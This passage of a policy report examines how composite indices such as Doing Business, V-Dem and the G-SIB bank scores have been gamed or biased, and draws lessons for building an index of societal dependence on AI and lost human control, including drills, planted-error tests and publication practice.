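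The revision also doesn't settle what the indicators are suitable for. Kelly, Dominello and Paik (2025) object in *A Global Trust Index for Sovereign & Sub-Sovereign Assessments* that Moody's, S&P and Fitch rely heavily on the indicators to rate governments' credit, despite the indicators' significant methodological problems.

### Whether democracy ratings follow the experts' mood

The most recent of these disputes is about possible expert bias. V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg, rates democracy with help from about 4,200 country experts, and its ratings show a worldwide decline in recent years. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at indicators that need little judgement, such as how well governing parties do in elections, and found little sign of a global decline. They suggest that pessimism about democracy worldwide may have led experts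 to rate their own countries more harshly.

The commentary *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* supports Little and Meng's position. It questions why V-Dem recorded a decline in Ukraine after the 2014 change of government, when the country had relatively free elections, a pluralistic media and no arrests of opposition leaders.

The objective indicators could also be misleading. A government can weaken the courts and intimidate journalists and still lose the next election. Experts would then be right to report a decline that election results don't show.

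V-Dem researchers tested the charge with an experiment, reported in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 334 of the project's experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. A randomly chosen half answered a question about the global trend before rating trends in their own country, and the other half answered it afterwards. If global pessimism affects local ratings, asking the global question first should have lowered them. The experts also rated the trend in restaurant quality, which has nothing to do with democracy. On the scale below, 0 is a substantial decline and 1 is a substantial improvement.

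| Trend in the expert's own country | Global question last | Global question first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The reminder made experts gloomier about restaurants but had no statistically significant effect on their views of democracy. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts' mood doesn't affect how they judge the subject they know best. They may be right, but the interval for democracy includes a drop of a tenth of the scale. The reminder was also weak, since most of the experts were already pessimistic and one more question was unlikely to make them much more so.

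Marquardt and colleagues also looked at the ratings these experts had given V-Dem for 2012 and 2023. On a scale from −1 to 1, their statistical model predicts a median change of −0.03 for the actual experts, who were mostly pessimistic, and 0.04 for an equally optimistic group. They consider this difference minor, but the average change in the ratings was only −0.03, so a bias of this size could account for the whole average decline. The difference may not be bias, though, because experts whose own countries have become less democratic have good reason to be pessimistic about the world. An average can also hide large declines in particular countries.

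In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Helmke and Rau found no signs of the same pessimism bias in 19 rounds of surveys about American democracy, though they couldn't test for it directly. Little and Meng write in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they wanted to provoke a debate rather than settle how democracy has changed. On this evidence, a strong pessimism bias seems unlikely, but a small one could still matter when the trend is also small.

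An index of lost control based on expert ratings would be more exposed to this problem. Democracy researchers can at least compare ratings with election results, but there are few records of who makes decisions when AI is involved. People who study AI also follow the same news, so one alarming incident could shift all their ratings at once.

The builder can measure such shifts by having experts rate the same written descriptions of fictitious organisations every year. Suppose the average rating rises from 40 to 46 for these descriptions and from 50 to 58 for real countries. The descriptions haven't changed, so about 6 of the 8 points probably come from stricter standards. Some of the experts should be new each year, because returning experts may remember their earlier answers. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, proposes mapping observable facts to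 expert ratings as another check. For lost control, those facts could be the results of tests with planted errors.

### Which failures better weights would have prevented

Better weights would have solved few of these problems:

| Cause | Example | Would better weights have helped? | Check for the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated data | China in Doing Business 2018 | No | Lock the data before calculating ranks, and log every correction |
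| Changed methods | Chile in Doing Business | Only by keeping them the same | Publish results under the old and new methods |
| Shared sources | Worldwide Governance Indicators (suspected) | Partly | Find out what each source relies on |
| Vague concepts | Worldwide Governance Indicators | No | Test raters on cases where the concepts separate |
| Expert bias | V-Dem (disputed) | Only if some experts are free of it | Have experts re-rate fixed descriptions |

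Someone who knows an index's weights can choose which data to manipulate. In China's case, putting less weight on credit law would have made changing that data less useful, but staff could have looked for a doubtful data point under another topic. In Chile's case, the trouble came from comparing editions that used different methods, which would have been misleading even if each edition's weights were defensible.

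Only the problem of shared sources is partly about weights. If the builder knows that two sources copy each other, giving each less weight is the right correction. But correlations alone don't reveal copying, so the builder has to investigate the sources before choosing the weights.

Weighting cannot remove an error that all the experts share. If every expert rates a country 10 points too high, any weighted average of their ratings is also 10 points too high. If only half of the experts have the bias, weights could help, but a method that gives more weight to experts who agree with each other might favour the biased half.

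## Whether such an index helps or misleads policymakers

People tampered with Doing Business because governments cared about their rank, and the World Bank had wanted them to care. Its staff wrote in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." An index of AI dependence might put governments under similar pressure. That would help if they became less dependent as a result, but not if they only learned to score better.

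### How a ranking changes what governments do

Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, tested whether 134 countries made it easier to start a business after the World Bank began ranking all countries in 2006. They controlled for each country's GDP, growth, political system and World Bank loans, and for the existing trend. The cost of starting a business fell about 5% below trend and the number of procedures about 2%, though both results are significant only at the 10% level. The number of days and the minimum capital showed no clear break from trend. The Bank had published ratings since 2002 and lists of the best and worst countries in 2005, so part of the effect may have come earlier.

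By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used Doing Business data to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places in the ranking, while the others made 1.2 a year and fell 13. The committees may not explain the whole difference, because the governments that cared most about the ranking were probably the most likely to set one up.

Doshi and colleagues also asked 150 American investment professionals whether they would recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy. Everyone saw the same four facts about growth, inflation, unemployment and income. One group also read that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another read that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank.

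| Comparison | Difference in willingness to recommend investing (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|
| 30th instead of 130th | 1.13 |
| No rank instead of 130th | 0.98 |
| 30th instead of no rank | 0.15 (not significant) |

A bad rank did a lot of damage, but a good one hardly helped. The effect on actual investment is probably smaller, because real investors have more than five facts to consider.

The four facts are about India, whose prime minister, Narendra Modi, had campaigned on the country's poor rank. In office he aimed to raise it from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, a government department published 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators. The government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to 1. It also scored India's states on a 98-point plan, and the finance minister used Bihar's 21st place to attack the state's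 chief minister before an election. India later climbed 30 places into the top 100. Modi celebrated while economic growth was at a three-year low, and the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi replied that he should ask Indians whether business had become easier for them. Doshi and colleagues think Modi would have been a reformer anyway, so the ranking probably influenced which reforms he chose more than whether he made any.

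### Reforms aimed at the score

Countries with reform committees gained 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 for other countries. The committees may have chosen better reforms, or only the ones that counted most toward the ranking. Doshi and colleagues compare this to teaching to the test but don't judge the quality of the reforms. They also cite research in which firms in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones. A government could therefore improve its rank by changing formal rules, with little effect on businesses.

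A government can sometimes raise its score on an AI readiness index with little effort. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, an index by Oxford Insights gave equal weight to ten indicators, including whether a country had an AI strategy and what share of its population used the internet. If the strategy indicator is scored as either 0 or 100, publishing a strategy adds 10 points to the overall score, while raising internet use from 50% to 80% adds only 3.

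In the 2026 note on AI readiness, Levy Yeyati warns that such incentives might lead countries to "invest for the index". The Levy Yeyati working paper gives examples. Saudi Arabia's 2024 data and AI strategy aims for the country to be among the top 15 in AI. The United Arab Emirates created AI ministries and recruited foreign talent, partly to rise in innovation rankings. Several Latin American countries have published AI strategies, often in English, with almost no budget to carry them out, though the paper calls this evidence anecdotal. These cases don't show what the governments would have done without the rankings, but the evidence from Doing Business makes the warning plausible.

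Rankings can also narrow the range of policies that governments consider. Erkkilä (2023), in *Global indicators and AI policy*, traced the data sources of four established indices, covering competitiveness, innovation, talent and human capital, and three new indices of AI readiness. The new indices drew most of their data from existing metrics and treated AI as a competition for talent and growth, which left little room for regulation or ethics. This network of sources also included Doing Business data, which fed the Global Competitiveness Index, according to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group.

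Erkkilä studied the rankings but not the governments that read them, so it is still unclear how much the rankings changed policy. But anyone building a dependence index should be wary of borrowing readiness data, because its producers chose it on the assumption that more AI is better.

### Banks that shrink at year-end

The scoring of global systemically important banks is a kind of dependence index with legal force. It estimates how much the financial system would suffer if a bank failed, and banks with high scores must hold more capital to absorb losses. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, explain the method. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, takes a sample of about 75 of the largest banks and calculates each bank's share of 13 indicators:

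indicator score = 10,000 × bank's amount / total for all banks in the sample

The total score is a weighted average of the indicator scores:

| Category | Weight | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20% | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | 20% | Claims, liabilities (10% each) |
| Interconnectedness | 20% | Assets and liabilities within the financial system, securities outstanding (6.67% each) |
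| Substitutability | 20% | Assets held for clients, payments (6.67% each); underwriting, trading volume (3.33% each) |
| Complexity | 20% | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |

The score puts a bank in one of five buckets, each with its own capital surcharge. The last column comes from 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report on the list of 25 November 2026:

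| Bucket | Score | Extra capital (share of risk-weighted assets) | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

A bank with €1 trillion in risk-weighted assets needs another €5 billion of capital if its score rises from 229 to 230. Most of the data describe a single day, the end of the financial year, which banks know in advance. Suppose a bank with a score of 231 holds 4% of the sample's derivatives. If it cuts them by a tenth just before the year ends and rebuilds the position in January, its score still drops by about 2.6 points, enough to move it down a bucket.

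Banks do shrink at year-end, but this could have other causes, such as holidays or other rules that use the same date. Naylor and colleagues therefore used data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022 to compare banks close to a bucket threshold with banks further away, before and after the surcharges began in 2016. The two groups had behaved similarly before, but afterwards the banks near a threshold cut their derivatives much more. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the year-end drop to the scoring. That half has a face value of €30 trillion, or 5% of the world total, even though derivatives make up only 6.67% of the score. They found a similar but less certain effect for repos, a form of short-term borrowing against securities.

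Other studies suggest that these cuts affect who has to hold extra capital. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik estimate in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* that year-end reductions lowered requirements for up to 13 banks in the European Union between 2014 and 2020, and kept three of them off the list entirely. Pliszka and Schlam found in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* that systemically important banks cut their exposures about twice as strongly as other banks at year-end, then raised them again more strongly in the new year.

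In *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, disputes the evidence of window dressing. The Forum has an interest in the outcome, since proposed reforms would require its members to measure the indicators daily. Its objections are stronger against simple comparisons of systemic banks with other banks than against Naylor and colleagues' design, because seasonal demand should not depend on how close a bank is to a threshold.

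In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee consults on G-SIB window dressing*. The Basel Committee confirms that the 2025 assessment still used year-end data.

The scores are also relative, so one bank's reductions change the others' scores, as the ECB (2023) points out. A bank that reports its normal level of activity can score higher because its rivals hid some of theirs. Fixed goalposts would prevent this in an AI dependence index.

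### An AI dependence score tied to rules

Using a sliding scale instead of a threshold removes most of the reward for small manipulations of a score near that threshold. Suppose a law required hospitals with a dependence score of 60 or more to set aside €2 million for outages. A hospital at 60 could save the whole sum by lowering its score by one point. If the law instead required €200,000 for each point above 50, the same hospital would still set aside €2 million, but lowering its score by one point would save it only €200,000.

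Testing hospitals in a random, unannounced week also helps. If auditors tested in the same week every year, a hospital would need fallback staff for only that week. If the week were random, a hospital with fallback staff for one week a year would have about a 2% chance of being ready.

The choice of indicators also determines how easy a score is to manipulate:

| Indicator | Cheap way to improve it | Version that is harder to manipulate |
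|---|---|---|
| Functions with a written fallback plan | Write more plans | Functions that pass an unannounced drill |
| Decisions that a person approves | Have staff click "approve" | Planted errors that staff catch |
| Number of AI suppliers under contract | Sign a second contract and never use it | Hours needed to switch when an auditor cuts off the main supplier |

Arbitrary weights do the most harm when organisations try to lower their scores as cheaply as possible, as even honest ones will. Suppose a hospital can lower either withdrawal loss or missing fallback by 10 points, and improving its fallback costs half as much. With equal weights, it will improve the fallback. If 10 points of either indicator do equal damage, this is the right choice, because it prevents the same damage for less money. But if 10 points of withdrawal loss do three times as much damage, the hospital could have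 prevented more damage for the same money by reducing withdrawal loss. Rough weights do less harm in a score that only informs the public than in one that determines what organisations must pay.

### One number or a dashboard

Kim and colleagues argue that a single number attracts media coverage, shows a trend and makes it easier to hold powerful actors to account. Doshi and colleagues found that the World Bank's Doing Business index had more media mentions between 2010 and 2017 than seven similar indices combined. But most of those were also composite indices, so this doesn't show that a single number attracts more coverage than a dashboard. The 2006 ranking is better evidence, because the Bank had already published much of the data without a full ranking, and it suggests a modest effect.

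The strongest recent precedent for a dashboard comes from the United Nations. In May 2025, the Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to recommend measures of progress. Its final report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), presents a dashboard and no composite index. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues think this reflects the difficulty of combining such different measures without arbitrary weights. However, the group's mandate was to recommend "a limited set" of indicators, which made a dashboard the natural answer. The group also wants a scientific committee to develop headline indicators, so it hasn't ruled out a more compact measure.

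A concrete decision makes the difference clearer. Suppose a minister wants to set a minimum human role in ambulance dispatch. An AI system proposes which ambulance to send, and a dispatcher approves the proposal. These invented figures describe the service before the new rule and a year later:

| Indicator | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Calls missed in the first hour without AI | 60% | 45% |
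| Shifts without enough staff who can dispatch by hand | 70% | 40% |
| Planted errors that dispatchers approve | 20% | 50% |
| Average of all three | 50 | 45 |

The minister can tell what people should be doing from the separate indicators, but not from the initial average of 50. Dispatchers already catch four out of five planted errors, so requiring a second approval would add little. The larger problem is that most shifts couldn't work without the AI system. The minister therefore requires the service to run some shifts by hand, so that staff keep the skill.

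A year later, the service has moved its best dispatchers to the manual shifts, and those who work with the AI system now approve half of the planted errors. The average has still improved, so the minister could announce a success. The dashboard shows the rise in approved errors, though the minister still has to judge whether the lower dependence was worth the loss of control. Separate indices for dependence and lost control would also show the problem, since dependence falls from 65 to 42.5 while lost control rises from 20 to 50.

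Good results elsewhere shouldn't offset a failure to meet a minimum human role, so an average is the wrong tool for enforcing one. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe an index in which an indicator that crosses its limit caps the whole score. For example, the index could give at least 70 to any service whose staff approve more than 30% of planted errors. The dispatch service's score would then rise from 50 to 70 instead of falling to 45. It would be simpler, though, to write the 30% limit into the rule without using the index.

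A single number is more useful for deciding which services to examine than for deciding what to require of them. A ministry responsible for 200 services can't study every dashboard closely, but it can inspect the 20 with the worst scores and any others that exceed a limit. It should then base its requirements on the individual indicators.

### Dates, low scores and high scores

An index of lost control makes it easy to extend the trend and announce a date when human control will end, as the AI Overlord Index does with December 2031. Such a date can mislead even if the trend is right. Governments may think they have until then to act, although some losses could become irreversible years earlier. If governments respond and the date passes without incident, people may also conclude that the warning was false. A projection for one indicator is easier to use. For example, if missing fallback stands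 at 40 and rises by 3 to 6 points a year, it will reach 70 in 5 to 10 years. A government can check that forecast every year and knows what it would have to do to prove it wrong.

A low score can be falsely reassuring because a national average hides single points of failure. If a country's payment system scores 100 for dependence and its other 19 essential services score 5 each, the average is below 10, but an AI outage would stop payments across the country. The builder should publish the score of the most dependent service next to the average. A low score can also mean that the indicators miss a new kind of dependence, so the builder should list what the index leaves out.

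The opposite risk is that a government welcomes a high score. Readiness rankings have led governments to treat heavy use of AI as an achievement, and a minister might present first place in AI dependence as proof of a modern economy. Leaving use out of the index makes this harder. Reversing the scale and publishing retained control as the headline figure also helps, because a government could then raise its score only by strengthening its fallbacks or reducing its withdrawal loss.

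Some governments will have good reasons to accept high dependence on AI, as they do with electricity. The index can't show whether the benefits justify that dependence. But a government that accepts it should be able to explain how it would cope with an outage, and the index's components would help the public check that explanation.

### How to publish the index

The Basel Committee's publication practice is a good model, although its use of year-end data is not. It publishes the indicators for each bank, the totals used to calculate the scores, the cut-off score and the bucket thresholds. Outsiders can therefore recompute a score and see how close a bank is to the next bucket. The builder of a dependence index should likewise publish every component, the formula and the goalposts in a file that anyone can download.

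The builder should also publish each score with its interval from the uncertainty analysis. If one country scores 52 (interval 45 to 60) and another scores 48 (interval 40 to 57), the builder should put them in the same group instead of ranking them. The interval matters even more near a legal threshold. If the threshold is 60, a hospital that scores 62 (interval 55 to 69) should get an inspection, not an automatic penalty.

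The builder should freeze the method for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and announce in advance when it will next be revised. A frozen method makes trends easier to interpret, but it also gives organisations time to learn to manipulate the score. The builder can limit this by varying the dates of drills, the services auditors visit and the errors they plant, while keeping the formula and indicators fixed.

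Each edition should also state what the index is for, because other people will find their own uses for it. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used parts of Doing Business to help decide which countries got funding. A dependence index could reasonably help governments choose where to run withdrawal drills and see whether fallbacks are improving. The builder should state that the index is unsuitable for allocating aid, setting penalties based on the total score or predicting when people will lose control. A government that wants to use it for one of these purposes anyway should first have to show that the indicators and weights are good enough for it.
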